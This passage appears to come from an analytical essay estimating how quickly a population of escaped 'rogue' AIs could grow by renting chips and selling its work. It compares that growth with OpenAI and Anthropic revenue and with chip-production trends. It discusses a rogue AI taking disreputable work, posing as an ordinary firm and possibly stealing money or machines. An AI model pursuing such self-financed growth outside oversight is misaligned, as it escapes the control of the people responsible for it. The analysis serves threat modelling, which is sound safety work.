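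OpenAI shows how suddenly revenue growth can stop. Its revenue rose 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). At that pace it would have doubled in about five months, and annualised revenue would have grown from $50 billion at the end of September to about $65 billion by the end of November. Instead it was still about $50 billion, some 20 percent below what the company had expected (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Forlini attributes the stall partly to a poorly received model and also describes growing competition. Customers didn't spend more, even though OpenAI still had computing power and cash.

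Chip production grows more slowly than either company did at its best. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for H100s. The total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to another Epoch AI analysis, doubling about every seven and a half months.

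Newer chips are better suited to running agents, which speeds growth somewhat. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents, counting memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months.

A small population of rogue AIs can grow faster than chip production by renting chips from other users. At the middle rate, doubling every 13 days, it would grow from one H100 to two million in about nine months. That is as much computing power as Broadcom, one of the largest chip suppliers, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Long before then, the population would be competing for chips with every AI company in the world, and would have to outbid them to keep growing at the same rate.

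### Faster or slower than the companies

A rogue AI has three advantages over Anthropic or OpenAI: it starts small, pays no wages and needs no research budget. Starting small matters more than it may seem, because the AI would need only a tiny share of the market to grow. At $5 an hour, 2,000 copies would earn about $88 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned at the start of 2024 and about a thousandth of what the market has since proved to be worth. The AI could also take work too small or too disreputable for a company.

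Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026 and most of the rest on other things. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million (Ehsan). A rogue AI could also save the 45 percent that did not go to computing and spend it on more chips, which gives the doubling time of 19 days.

But Anthropic's record suggests that a doubling time of 19 days is too optimistic. Its spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so it takes six months to double, more than nine times as long. Spending on wages and research can't explain the gap, because Anthropic isn't short of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October. It could have bought computing power much faster if enough chips had been for sale and enough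 customers had been waiting. A rogue AI would face both limits and have fewer ways around them.

The assumption about contracts matters most. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030. Those agreements reserve chips that don't exist yet, and suppliers sign them because they can take Anthropic to court. A rogue AI has no legal standing, so it would have to pay in advance for whatever capacity companies like Anthropic hadn't reserved. It also couldn't borrow against next year's income, sell shares, or sue a client who refused to pay.

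A rogue AI would also struggle to win large business customers, who matter most to revenue. About 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, InterCapital reports, and the number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months (Ehsan). Few companies would sign a contract of that size with a seller they couldn't identify. A rogue AI could pose as an ordinary firm, but customers check sellers more closely before signing larger contracts.

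A rogue population's advantages are therefore strongest when it is small, and its handicaps grow as it does. A few hundred copies with a substantial profit margin could plausibly double in weeks, several times faster than any AI company. For a million copies to earn $5 an hour each, customers would have to pay them $44 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI takes in. OpenAI reached that revenue with a famous product, more than a billion users and enormous sums from investors, and it has stopped growing for now. Without any of these, a rogue population of that size would probably grow more slowly than the AI companies do, unless it stole most of its money or machines.
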